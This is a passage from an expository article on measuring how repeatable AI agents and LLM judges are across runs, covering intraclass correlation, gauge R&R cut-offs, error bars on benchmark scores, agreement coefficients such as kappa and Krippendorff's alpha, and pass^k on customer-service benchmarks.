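
GPT-5 was more repeatable than GPT-4o only on Level 1. On Level 3, GPT-5's runs disagreed about twice as often as GPT-4o's, even though its ICC was twice as high. GPT-4o failed nearly every Level 3 question on nearly every run, so its results varied little. Its ICC was low because most of that variation came from occasional lucky runs.

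Two wrong answers count as agreement in these rates, even if the answers differ. GPT-4o may therefore have been much less repeatable on Level 3 than the 9% rate suggests, but pass/fail marks are not enough to tell.

Mustahsan and colleagues advise developers replacing one agent with another to trust a gain in accuracy only if the ICC also improves. Their own FRAMES results are a good reason not to follow this rule. GPT-5 with search answered 77.3% correctly, compared with 63.5% for GPT-4o with search, but its ICC was lower, at 0.496 against 0.735. GPT-5 was in fact less repeatable, with 18% of pairs of runs disagreeing against 13%. But even a user who needed two correct runs in a row would do better with GPT-5, because the chance that both are right is accuracy minus half the disagreement rate, which is about 68% for GPT-5 and 57% for GPT-4o.

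### The same agent on different questions

The ICC is a share of variance, so it depends on the questions as well as the agent. If Agent A had received only the easier half of its test, with a success rate of 90% on every question, its ICC would have been zero, even though its runs would still have disagreed 18% of the time.

GPT-4o with search shows the effect in real data. Its ICC was 0.304 on GAIA's Level 3 and 0.735 on FRAMES, although its runs disagreed slightly more often on FRAMES. Mustahsan and colleagues also ran it on 50 GAIA questions drawn from all three levels, where its ICC was 0.671, higher than on any single level. Mixing hard and easy questions raises the ICC by adding variance between questions. This probably does not explain the whole increase, since pooling the figures for the three full levels gives an ICC of only about 0.61. The rest would come from which 50 questions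 were sampled.

Sports scientists have the same problem when they test athletes of similar ability. *A New View of Statistics* shows how to apply a result to another group by combining the error between trials from one study with the spread between people in the other. This is risky with pass/fail results because the error between runs, p(1 − p), depends on how hard the questions are. Hopkins (2000) considers the variation within each subject the most important measure of reliability for researchers because it determines how precisely they can measure a change. The equivalent for an agent is the variance between runs. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend reporting it alongside the ICC, though their results tables list the variance between questions instead.

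Evaluators who want to rank agents need a different ratio. In educational testing, a test measures the people who take it, and the questions are part of the instrument. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, therefore defines reliability as the share of variance that comes from differences between models, not from differences in question difficulty. If every agent always passed the same easy questions and failed the same hard ones, each agent would have an ICC of 1, but evaluators could not rank them.

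### Three sets of cut-offs

Mustahsan and colleagues call an ICC of 0.75 or more good, 0.50 to 0.75 moderate, and anything lower poor. They take these cut-offs from a 2016 guideline by Koo and Li in a journal of chiropractic medicine. The industrial limits apply to the %GRR, the square root of the gauge's share of the variance. That share is 1 − ICC, so

%GRR = √(1 − ICC)

| ICC | %GRR | Health-research guideline | AIAG limits | Wheeler's classes |
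|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10% | good | upper limit of "acceptable" | first |
| 0.91 | 30% | good | upper limit of "may be acceptable" | first |
| 0.80 | 45% | good | unacceptable | lower limit of first |
| 0.75 | 50% | lower limit of "good" | unacceptable | second |
| 0.50 | 71% | lower limit of "moderate" | unacceptable | lower limit of second |
| 0.20 | 89% | poor | unacceptable | lower limit of third |

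An agent with a "good" ICC of 0.75 would thus fail the industrial gauge test by a wide margin. GPT-5's ICC of 0.774 on Level 1, the best result on GAIA, gives a %GRR of 48%, and GPT-4o's 0.304 on Level 3 gives 83%. A full gauge study would also vary the prompt, which would probably raise both percentages.

The cut-offs come from fields with different expectations. Wheeler (2021), in *Problems With the AIAG Gauge R&R Study*, traces the industrial procedure to General Motors in the 1960s. Carmakers use gauges to accept or reject individual parts, and they can often replace a bad gauge with a better one. Health researchers usually measure people, whose condition and cooperation vary, and they often compare group averages. Many of their measures could not reach an ICC of 0.99. These differences don't show that either 0.75 or 0.91 is the right figure for an agent. SPC for Excel quotes a warning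 in AIAG's manual against accepting or rejecting a gauge based only on the manual's cut-offs.

Wheeler objects that the AIAG limits compare standard deviations, which overstates the effect of measurement error. In an example from SPC for Excel, a gauge with a %GRR of 32% fails, although real differences between parts account for 90% of the variance in its readings.

His alternative classes depend on what noise does to a control chart, on which a factory plots its measurements over time to notice when the process changes. Measurement error widens the normal scatter of the points, so a real shift stands out less. Relative to that scatter, the shift shrinks by a factor of √ICC. At an ICC of 0.8 it loses about 10% of its apparent size, at 0.5 about 30%, and at 0.2 about 55%. These are the boundaries between the classes:

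- A first-class gauge has a better than 99% chance of revealing a large shift (three standard errors) within ten samples, using only the rule that a point outside the chart's limits signals a change.
- A second-class gauge has a better than 88% chance with the same rule.
- A third-class gauge has a better than 91% chance, but only if the engineer also looks for three subtler patterns in the points.
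- For a fourth-class gauge, the chance quickly disappears.

Some of Wheeler's readers disagreed with him. Michael Petrovich, who had reviewed thousands of industrial measurement systems, called any ratio to the total variation in a study "bogus" because the ratio depends on how the engineer picked the few parts studied. Wheeler defended the ICC as theoretically sound but agreed that such ratios are very uncertain in studies with ten or fewer parts. Another reader complained that the classes don't account for whether a part meets its specification. *The Intraclass Correlation Coefficient* (Wheeler, 2010) treats that as a separate question from whether a gauge can track a process.

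Wheeler's classes make sense for a developer who tracks an agent's average score across versions, which is much like watching a control chart. A person who asks a research question once, like a casualty who gets one triage reading, would learn more from the agent's accuracy and its disagreement rate on similar questions.

### How many runs the ICC needs

Mustahsan and colleagues found that the ICC fell as they added runs. For GPT-4o on Level 3, it fell from 0.428 with two runs per question to 0.304 with 64. They attribute the fall to regression to the mean and conclude that an evaluator needs 8 to 16 runs per question on Levels 1 and 2, and about 32 on Level 3.

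Most of the fall happens simply because they estimate the variance between questions from the observed success rates, which reflect luck as well as difficulty. With two runs per question, even questions of identical difficulty would score 0%, 50% or 100%. On average, luck inflates the estimate by the variance between runs divided by the number of runs. Stanford AIMS Lab describes the same inflation in estimates of how much models differ in ability, and corrects it by subtracting the expected noise. The ANOVA formulas for gauge studies also subtract it.

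The published figures for 64 runs are enough to predict how large the ICC should look with fewer runs if nobody subtracts the noise:

| Runs per question | GPT-4o, reported | GPT-4o, predicted | GPT-5, reported | GPT-5, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.428 | 0.480 | 0.686 | 0.686 |
| 4 | 0.382 | 0.402 | 0.658 | 0.659 |
| 8 | 0.341 | 0.353 | 0.636 | 0.643 |
| 16 | 0.322 | 0.326 | 0.631 | 0.635 |

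The prediction is almost exact for GPT-5 and slightly too steep for GPT-4o. With 64 runs the inflation is negligible, and subtracting it would lower GPT-4o's ICC only from 0.304 to about 0.296. The inflation matters more for o4-mini deep research, a slower and more expensive agent that had only eight runs per question. Subtracting it lowers that agent's ICC on GAIA from 0.621 to about 0.60.

An evaluator who subtracts the noise can therefore get a roughly unbiased ICC from as few as two runs per question. The estimate will still be imprecise if there are few questions, and more runs improve its precision only up to a point.

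### Error bars on a benchmark score

A benchmark score would come out differently if someone repeated the evaluation. How differently depends on whether they rerun the same questions or also draw new ones. With n items and T runs of each, the variance of the average score over both kinds of change is

variance of the score = (variance between items) / n + (variance between runs) / (n × T)

The *standard error* is the square root of this, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score. Adding items shrinks both terms, but adding runs shrinks only the second.

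Mustahsan and colleagues also give a simpler formula for the standard error, √(m(1 − m)/(nT)), which treats every run as a new question. For GPT-4o on Level 3, it treats 26 questions as 1,664 independent ones and gives an interval of ±1.2 percentage points. Their published interval is ±5.6 points because they calculated it from the average score on each question. For GPT-5, the simple formula gives ±2.4 points, compared with a published interval of ±16. Multiplying the simple standard error by √(1 + (T − 1) × ICC) corrects it. This factor is 1 when the ICC is zero and rises to √T when the ICC is 1, because the repeats then add no information.

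Since items reduce both terms, a fixed budget usually goes furthest with many items and few runs. Mustahsan and colleagues compare two ways to spend 400 runs and find that 100 items with four runs each give a 68% smaller standard error than 10 items with 40 runs each. They assume that the variance between items is five times the variance between runs. That implies an ICC of 0.83, higher than any they measured, but the advice survives more realistic numbers. For GPT-5 on FRAMES, where the two variances are about equal, the standard errors would be:

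| Questions | Runs of each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 9.4 points |
| 100 | 4 | 3.3 points |
| 400 | 1 | 2.1 points |

The 100-question design is still 65% better than the 10-question one. By the same calculation, the study's 3,200 runs on 50 FRAMES questions gave a standard error of 4.2 points. Running all 824 questions four times would have taken only 3% more runs and reduced the error to about 1.2 points. The study aimed to examine variation between runs closely, which partly justifies running fewer questions more times.

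One run per question gives the most precise score, but an evaluator needs at least two to separate the two variances and measure the disagreement rate. Repeats are also the only way to add runs once every question has been used. Their value is limited on a test as small as GAIA's Level 3, which has 26 questions. Even with unlimited runs, GPT-5's score there would have a standard error of nearly 8 points as an estimate of its performance on similar questions.

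### Run-to-run noise in coding benchmarks

Published scores often come from one run per task. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* finds that the statistical tools already exist but evaluators have adopted them unevenly. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested how relying on one run affects results, using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from GitHub. An agent solves a problem if its change to the code passes the tests. The researchers combined three open-weight models with two harnesses and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on every problem, for 60,000 attempts in all.

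The highest and lowest of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. The standard deviation between scores ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, and setting the temperature to zero did not reduce it. Bjarnason and colleagues traced one pair of temperature-zero runs that were identical for 93 tokens. At the 94th, one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". In one run, the agent then searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while in the other it searched the whole directory and solved the problem.

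Since the 500 problems stayed the same, only the second term of the variance formula contributed to the variance of the scores. Multiplying that variance by 500 therefore gives a rough estimate of the variance between runs on a single problem. DeepSWE-preview scored 34.4% on average with one harness, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which implies that about 22% of pairs of runs disagreed and that the ICC was about 0.5. For Devstral-2, which averaged 63.5% with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, the estimates are about 12% disagreement and an ICC of 0.74. Coding agents seem to fall in much the same range as the web-research agents, although a standard deviation based on ten scores is imprecise.

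Bjarnason and colleagues also calculated how many runs of the whole benchmark each agent needs for a good chance (80%) of detecting a real improvement at the 5% significance level:

| Real improvement | Runs at the lowest noise (0.7 points) | Runs at the median noise (1.5 points) | Runs at the highest noise (1.8 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

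So leaderboard gains of two or three points from single runs are well within the noise. But 36 runs would show only that one agent is better on these 500 problems. For Devstral-2, the choice of problems contributes a standard error of about 1.8 points, and repeating the runs can't reduce it.

Comparing two agents on the same problems helps, because a hard problem lowers both scores. For one run per agent, Mustahsan and colleagues recommend McNemar's test, which counts only the problems that exactly one agent solved. If those counts are a and b, the test statistic is

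(|a − b| − 1)² / (a + b)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Suppose that, out of 500 problems, one agent solves 40 that the other misses and misses 25 that the other solves. It leads by three points, but the statistic is 14²/65, or 3.0, so the lead could easily be luck. With several runs, the evaluator can average each agent's results on each problem, then redraw the problems at random many times to see how much the lead varies. This method is called the *paired bootstrap*.

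An average can also hide how unevenly the noise is spread. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a comparison in which one system led by 0.054 on a group of tasks, and a single task contributed an advantage of 0.300. Nobody had repeated the runs, so it was impossible to tell whether that task's result would recur. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense-claim task in one run and 0.10 in another, while Doubao scored 0.10 in all three runs.

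*AgentLens* (2026) reports a more systematic check on a coding benchmark with 32 test cases. Over five repeats, the open-weight model GLM-5.1 averaged 67.3 out of 100 with a standard deviation of only 0.94, even though half the cases gave mixed results. It passed 15 cases every time, failed one every time and varied on the other 16. Extra runs are most useful on cases like those 16, because a case that always passes or always fails adds no noise between runs. Five passes in a row are weak evidence that a case always passes, though, because an agent with a 90% success rate on a case would still pass it five times in a row 59% of the time.

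## Automated judges asked for the same verdict again

In the web-research study, a second language model, called an *LLM judge*, marked every answer right or wrong. Evaluators also use LLM judges to grade summaries, pick the better of two chatbot answers, or check whether an agent did anything unsafe. An evaluator should check a judge's repeatability before relying on its scores, as with a factory gauge.

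Most verdicts are categories, such as "safe" and "unsafe". The share of identical verdicts is hard to interpret when one verdict is much more common than the others. An agent that denied 5% of refund requests at random would still give the same verdict twice on about 90% of them. Statisticians therefore use *agreement coefficients*, which compare the observed agreement with the amount expected by chance.

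### How factories check inspectors

Some factory inspectors pass or fail parts by eye, for example when they look for scratches in paint. Engineers test them with *attribute agreement analysis*. Several inspectors classify the same parts at least twice, without seeing their earlier verdicts, and the engineer compares:

- each inspector's verdicts with that inspector's own earlier ones, to measure repeatability
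- different inspectors' verdicts with each other, to measure reproducibility
- each inspector's verdicts with a standard, usually set by experts, to measure accuracy.

An evaluator can make the same comparisons between repeated runs of a judge, between judges with different prompts or models, and between a judge and human labels. A judge with good repeatability can still be biased. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) asked 21 models which of two chatbot answers was better, showing each pair in both orders. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash repeated their verdicts very reliably, with coefficients above 0.95, but they favored the answer in one position, choosing it about 69% and 63% of the time, respectively.

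Software for attribute agreement analysis usually counts a part as consistent only if an inspector's repeated ratings of it all match, so the share of consistent parts falls with more repeats.

### Five measures of the same decisions

Suppose a shop sends 100 refund requests to its agent twice:

| | Second run approves | Second run denies |
|---|---|---|
| First run approves | 91 | 4 |
| First run denies | 4 | 1 |

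The runs agree on 92 requests, so the *percent agreement* is 0.92. But each run denied only five requests. Two runs that each denied a random 5% would agree with probability 0.95² + 0.05², or 0.905. Most agreement coefficients rescale the observed agreement so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect:

coefficient = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

They differ mainly in how they calculate chance agreement:

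- *Cohen's kappa* compares two raters and uses each rater's own share of each verdict.
- *Fleiss' kappa* allows more than two raters and pools their verdicts into a single set of shares.
- *Krippendorff's alpha* also pools the verdicts, but it works with disagreement: 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance). It includes a correction for small samples, allows missing verdicts and can count some disagreements as worse than others.
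- *Gwet's AC1* assumes that raters guess only on hard cases, and that such cases are rare when nearly all verdicts are the same. If a share p of the verdicts are denials, its chance agreement is 2p(1 − p), which is 0.095 here.

*Specific agreement* is calculated separately for each verdict, without correcting for chance. It is twice the number of requests on which both runs gave that verdict, divided by the total number of times the two runs gave it.

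| Measure | Calculation | Result | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 92/100 | 0.92 | How often a second run gives the same decision |
| Cohen's and Fleiss' kappa | (0.92 − 0.905)/0.095 | 0.16 | How far the runs agree beyond random approvals and denials at the same rates |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 1 − 0.08/0.0955 | 0.16 | The same, adjusted for sample size |
| Gwet's AC1 | (0.92 − 0.095)/0.905 | 0.91 | How far the runs agree if guessing is rare |
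| Specific agreement on denials | 2/(2 + 8) | 0.20 | How often a second run repeats a denial |

Percent agreement shows a shop how many outcomes would change on a second run. Kappa and alpha show whether the decisions depend on the requests, and values of 0.16 mean that they barely do. For a customer whose request the agent has just denied, the most important figure is the specific agreement for denials. It is 0.20, so another run would have denied the request only one time in five. The specific agreement for approvals is 182/190, or 0.96.

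For yes/no decisions, Fleiss' kappa is the same quantity as the ICC used for pass/fail results. Rearranging the earlier formula for the disagreement rate gives ICC = 1 − D/[2m(1 − m)], where 2m(1 − m) is the disagreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0.16 therefore means only 16% of the variance comes from real differences between requests. The %GRR is √0.84, or 92%, so the agent fails as a gauge even though 92% of its decisions repeat.

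Kappa is also unstable when a verdict is rare. If both runs had denied two of the eight split requests, percent agreement would have risen only to 0.94, but kappa would have tripled to 0.47.

### Choosing a coefficient

Cohen's kappa suits two raters with different, consistent tendencies, such as an automated judge and a human expert. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha are better suited to repeated runs of one configuration, because they pool the verdicts and the runs are interchangeable.

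If the first run approves all eight split requests and the second denies them, Cohen's kappa rises to 0.19 because it accounts for the second run's lower approval rate, while Fleiss' kappa stays at 0.16. All eight splits would go the same way by chance only once in 128 times, so this pattern would suggest that the model had changed between the runs.

Alpha is more practical than Fleiss' kappa when some runs crash or a judge declines to answer, because Fleiss' kappa requires the same number of verdicts for every item.

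For ordered categories, such as triage levels or grades from 1 to 5, it makes sense to count large disagreements more than small ones. Weighted versions of Cohen's kappa do this, as does alpha with a suitable measure of distance. With squared weights, a split between grades 1 and 5 counts 16 times as much as one between 1 and 2. The order of the categories must reflect how serious each disagreement is. In disaster triage, for example, the result would depend on whether black is placed next to green or next to red. The outcomes "approve", "deny" and "pass to a human" have no natural order, so all disagreements among them should count equally unless the shop can say which are more serious.

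### 75 identical ratings and an alpha of zero

Rare verdicts had an even starker effect with real judges than in the refund example. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) presents a scheme for grading how carefully developers have built an AI agent. Three judges, nearly all of them runs of Claude Sonnet 5.5, read the code and documentation of 30 public agent projects and rated each project on 40 criteria from 0 to 3. On a criterion called "Instructions owned and explicit", 75 of the 76 ratings were a 2 and the other was a 1, yet alpha was 0.00.

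A single dissenting rating always gives an alpha of zero. The disagreement expected by chance is, in effect, the disagreement that would result from reassigning the same ratings to the projects at random. The lone 1 would still be compared only with 2s, so it would cause as much disagreement as it did in the real data. Observed and expected disagreement are therefore equal, even with one dissent in a million ratings. If the dissenting judge had also given a 2, alpha would have been undefined, because both disagreements would have been zero.

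Some of the criteria matter more than others. A rating below 2 on any of the main safety criteria limits a project to level 1 on a scale from 0 to 7. Naik and colleagues therefore also measured how often pairs of judges agreed on whether a project passed. Specific agreement here is how often a second judge also found a shortfall when one judge had found one:

| Safety criterion | Alpha, all ratings | AC1, pass or fail | Specific agreement on shortfalls |
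|---|---|---|---|
| Runs bounded | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Execution isolated | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Consequential actions controlled | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Untrusted input separated | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| Failures surfaced | 0.22 | 0.92 | 0.25 |

"Failures surfaced", which concerns whether an agent reports its errors, has the second-highest AC1 in the table. But when one judge found a shortfall, another agreed only 25% of the time. AC1 is high because shortfalls were rare and the judges nearly always agreed on the projects that passed. The rarity of shortfalls also makes the 25% imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 50%. "Execution isolated" has a much lower AC1, but its shortfalls were common and the judges agreed on most of them.

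A low alpha can also be harmless. "Runnable" had an alpha of 0.50, but 74 of its 80 ratings were a 2 and none was low enough to affect a project's level. Naik and colleagues plan to use specific agreement on shortfalls, instead of alpha, to assess criteria that can limit a project's level.

Alpha can also stay high when projects' levels change, because it leaves out missing ratings. When a fresh panel of judges read the same files, 27 of the 30 projects kept their level. In another comparison, most projects also had a different selection of files, and only 11 of 22 levels stayed the same, about as many as expected by chance. The alpha of the individual ratings was still 0.81. Judges could decline to rate a criterion if they had not seen the relevant file, and alpha skipped every criterion that only one panel had rated, even though those gaps could still change a project's level.

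The same effect appears when judges give numerical scores. In *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) had judges score each record of an agent's work five times on a scale from 0 to 1. On coding tasks, efficiency scores varied less between runs than tool-use scores, with an average standard deviation of 0.041 compared with 0.078. Efficiency still had the lower alpha, at 0.62 compared with 0.83, probably because its scores differed less from one record to the next.

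### Arguments for and against correcting for chance

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, argue for the correction with an example much like the refund table. If two raters each use one label 95% of the time, 90% agreement is slightly worse than chance, even though it sounds impressive. They add that uncorrected figures are hard to compare across studies, because chance agreement is 50% with two equally common labels and 33% with three.

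Correction also helps detect a judge that is consistent only because it gives everything the same verdict. Jia and colleagues used a program to rewrite the prompt of their least consistent judge, which graded agents' plans, so that its scores would vary less between runs. A prompt that made the judge give every plan the same score would have met that goal perfectly, but alpha would have revealed the problem. Alpha rose from 0.63 to 0.81, so the judge was still distinguishing between plans.

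The main objection to kappa and alpha is that they compare the agent with an imaginary one that decides at random. A shop may only want to know how many outcomes would change on a second attempt, and percent agreement gives that. Like the ICC, both also depend on the mix of cases, so an agent that receives almost no invalid requests may have a kappa near zero.

AC1 avoids these low values, but it can be far too high. The agent that denies a random 5% of requests without reading them would have a kappa of zero and an AC1 of 0.90. An evaluator who saw only the AC1 could mistake the agent for a reliable one.

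Correcting for chance agreement makes little difference when verdicts are fairly balanced. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) tested 12 judge models five times each and found at least 95.5% agreement throughout. Fleiss' kappa led to the same conclusion, so the paper calls it unnecessary. That advice would not hold when one verdict is much more common than the other. At 95.5% agreement, kappa is 0.91 if two verdicts are equally common but only 0.53 if they are split 95 to 5.

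A comparison between a judge and human labels can be misleading in the same way. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), people labeled 96% of the answer pairs with only a slight difference in quality as ties. Commercial judges under stricter instructions agreed with the human labels on 94% to 96% of these pairs, but a judge that always answered "tie" would have done as well. Claude labeled 42% of the pairs with a moderate difference as ties, compared with 9% for people. Only 12% of Claude's ties matched a human one, barely more than the 9% expected by chance.

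Raw and chance-corrected agreement also need to cover the same items to be comparable. Norman and colleagues report that Gemini 3.1 Pro matched human preferences 85% of the time on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, but had a kappa of only 0.51. The 85% leaves out every pair that people called a tie, while the kappa apparently includes them, which probably accounts for much of the gap. Norman and colleagues attribute such gaps to chance agreement. But they describe the labels as balanced between the first answer, the second answer and a tie, which would make chance agreement about 33% and, with 85% raw agreement, kappa about 0.77.

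An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by publishing the full table of counts, so readers can calculate any of the measures. Testing more of the rare cases also helps. Factories often include many defective and borderline parts in an agreement study for this reason, and a shop could include more requests that it expects the agent to deny. This would make specific agreement and kappa more precise, but the percent agreement would no longer apply to ordinary customers' requests unless the shop reweighted the results to match its usual mix.

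### How often judges contradict themselves

Haldar and Hockenmaier tested three open-weight judges, running each three times on the same items with the same prompt and settings. In one task, the judges decided whether summaries were consistent with their source articles. In another, they chose the better conversation in each of 761 pairs from MT-Bench or declared a tie.

| Judge | Alpha, summaries | Alpha, conversations |
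|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled version | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

All six figures are below 0.8, which Haldar and Hockenmaier treat as the threshold for good agreement. A rare verdict cannot explain the low values on the conversations, because even Qwen gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61% of pairs. If the remaining pairs all split two against one, two runs disagreed on about 26% of pairs on average.

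In a third task, the judges graded summaries from 1 to 5 on four qualities. DeepSeek and Qwen were consistent on coherence and factual accuracy but had very low alphas for fluency. Alpha alone does not show whether their fluency grades were erratic or whether nearly every summary got the same grade.

Taking the majority of three runs improved the judges' accuracy on the first task by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points, averaged over the two labels. Haldar and Hockenmaier also conclude that turning off random sampling makes judges less accurate. Their evidence is weak, because accuracy fell by at most 0.7 points and never by more than its standard deviation between runs.

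*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) used far more runs on far fewer items. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared two answers to each of 29 questions 50 times. Yagubyan measured the *flip rate*, the share of trials that differed from the most common verdict. It averaged 13.6%, but the median was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other. Each judge had eight questions with a flip rate above 20%. The highest was 56%, and a rate above 50% was possible because a judge could also call a tie.

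Yagubyan interprets 13.6% as the chance that a verdict would change if someone ran the evaluation again. That chance is higher, as in the refund example, where nine approvals and one denial gave a flip rate of 10% but a disagreement rate of 18%. The published averages imply a disagreement rate between 14% and 23% across all the questions.

Some of this disagreement may come from the order of the answers rather than poor repeatability. Yagubyan randomized which answer came first, so a judge that favored the first answer would sometimes change its verdict when the order changed. The answers were also deliberately close in quality, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. Judges would probably be more consistent when one answer was clearly better.

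Majority voting is less effective than the average flip rate suggests because flips are concentrated in a few questions. If every question had a flip rate of 13.6%, the majority of three trials would match the usual verdict 95% of the time. In Yagubyan's data, three trials reached only 90%, and reaching 95% took 11. The 15 least stable questions needed 15 trials to reach 90%. A few extra votes help little when a judge's verdicts on a question split almost evenly, so it is more efficient to run every question a few times and use the remaining trials on those with split verdicts.

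Newer judges can be much more repeatable. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 94% of items the same score in all three runs at temperature zero. But that setting did not make a pass/fail safety judge fully repeatable in Tamba's *Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026).

### A tool for testing judges

Evaluators can run these checks with free software from the research organization RAND, described in *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026). It tests a judge on the user's own data. One test sends the judge identical copies of each item. Others reword an answer, change its length or layout, or rewrite it so that the correct verdict is reversed. For agents, the software can edit the record of a run to show the agent breaking a rule, then check whether the judge detects the violation. A person can review the altered items before the test.

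Dev and colleagues tested four judges on 10 to 16 items from each of four benchmarks. No judge was reliable on all four benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.5 detected 11 of 16 violations planted in agents' records, while GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick each detected 14. With so few items, a difference of three could easily be due to chance.

The scores for identical copies averaged 83% on a benchmark of security risks but only 38% on student essays, which the judges graded from 1 to 6. The software counts how often a verdict matches the expected one, so a judge that gave every copy of an essay the same wrong grade would score zero despite perfect repeatability. To measure repeatability alone, a user would have to compare the copies' verdicts with each other.

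## Customer-service and computer-use agents tested on repeated success

Benchmarks for customer-service agents compare each run with a correct outcome, whereas agreement coefficients compare verdicts with each other. Several of these benchmarks now report repeated success, usually with *pass^k* (read "pass hat k"), the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k runs on the same task.

### Success in every run

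Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced pass^k in *τ-bench*, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests to a fictional shop or airline. The agent can read and change records in a database and must follow a written policy, while a second language model plays the customer. At the end, a program checks whether the database matches the one correct final state and whether the agent gave the customer any required information, such as the amount of a refund.

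Programmers already had a similar measure called *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. It suits programming because programmers can use automatic tests to find the attempt that works. A shop can't issue a refund five times and keep only the correct one, so Yao and colleagues required every run to succeed.

If an agent succeeds in c of n runs on a task, the estimates for that task are

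pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The first formula gives the share of all groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. With nine successes in ten runs, 36 of the 45 pairs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 80%. Squaring the observed success rate gives 81%, which is slightly too high on average. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks.

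Two agents with the same average success can differ greatly on pass^k:

| | Succeeds 90% of the time on every task | Always solves the same 90% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| pass^8 | 43% | 90% |
| pass@8 | almost 100% | 90% |
| Pairs of runs that disagree | 18% | 0% |

Both agents fail one customer in ten, but the second always fails on the same tasks, so a shop could find those tasks in testing and send them to a person.

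Pass^k depends on the number of runs, as does the share of items that split at least once. For the first agent, pass^k is 73% with three runs and 12% with 20.

The best agent in the original study, GPT-4o, succeeded in 61% of runs on the shop's tasks, but its pass^8 was below 25%. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, pass^8 would have been about 2% (0.61⁸). If it had always solved some tasks and never the others, pass^8 would have been 61%. The agent ran at temperature 0, but the simulated customer ran at temperature 1 and worded its messages differently each time. Some of the variation came from this customer, so pass^k on this benchmark does not measure the agent's repeatability alone. Yao and colleagues wanted to include this variation because real customers also phrase the same request in different ways.

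### Results for newer models

Newer models succeed more often, but many still have a large gap between average and repeated success. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, including retail orders, hotel bookings and insurance claims. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of runs and completed 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times, a measure called pass^20. Kimi-K3 succeeded in 57.4% of runs but had a pass^20 of only 17.6%, so it was nine points behind Claude Opus 5 on average success and 30 points behind on repeated success. Qwen3.8-27B completed 89.4% of the tasks at least once but only 10.9% every time, so its results varied on 78% of the tasks.

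*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that pass@k describes only the current model and neither predicts nor limits what the model could do after training. A high pass@k may still encourage a developer to train the model further, since the model can already find a solution on some attempts.

With exactly three runs per task, the gap between pass@3 and pass^3 also gives the disagreement rate. The gap is the share of tasks with mixed results. Each of those tasks must split two to one, so two of its three pairs of runs disagree, and the disagreement rate is two thirds of the gap. On *E-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-step tasks in software products, Kimi-K3 completed 87.6% of tasks at least once and 58.8% every time. The gap of 28.8 points gives a disagreement rate of 19%. GPT-5.5 completed 83.0% at least once and 57.6% every time,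 which gives 17%.

### Fifteen models and twelve measures

Pass^k combines two questions: whether an agent can do a task and whether it does so consistently. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tried to measure consistency separately from success. They borrowed four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

- consistency between repeated runs
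- robustness to changed conditions
- predictability, meaning whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results
- safety, meaning how often the agent breaks rules and how much harm this does.

They divided these into twelve measures and applied them to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 GAIA questions and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They left out the other 24 airline tasks, in which other researchers had found errors such as wrong answer keys. Each model attempted every task five times. The temperature was zero except for reasoning models, which do not let users set it. In further runs, they reworded the tasks, made tools fail or changed the format of the data.

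Consistency has three parts, one of which has two measures:

| Part | What it compares | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | Successes and failures | Average of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed |
| Actions, by frequency | How often each run uses each type of action | 1 − average Jensen–Shannon divergence between pairs of runs |
| Actions, by order | The sequence of actions in each run | 1 − average edit distance between pairs of runs, divided by the length of the longer run |
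| Resources | Cost, time, number of calls and so on | exp(−average of standard deviation / mean) |

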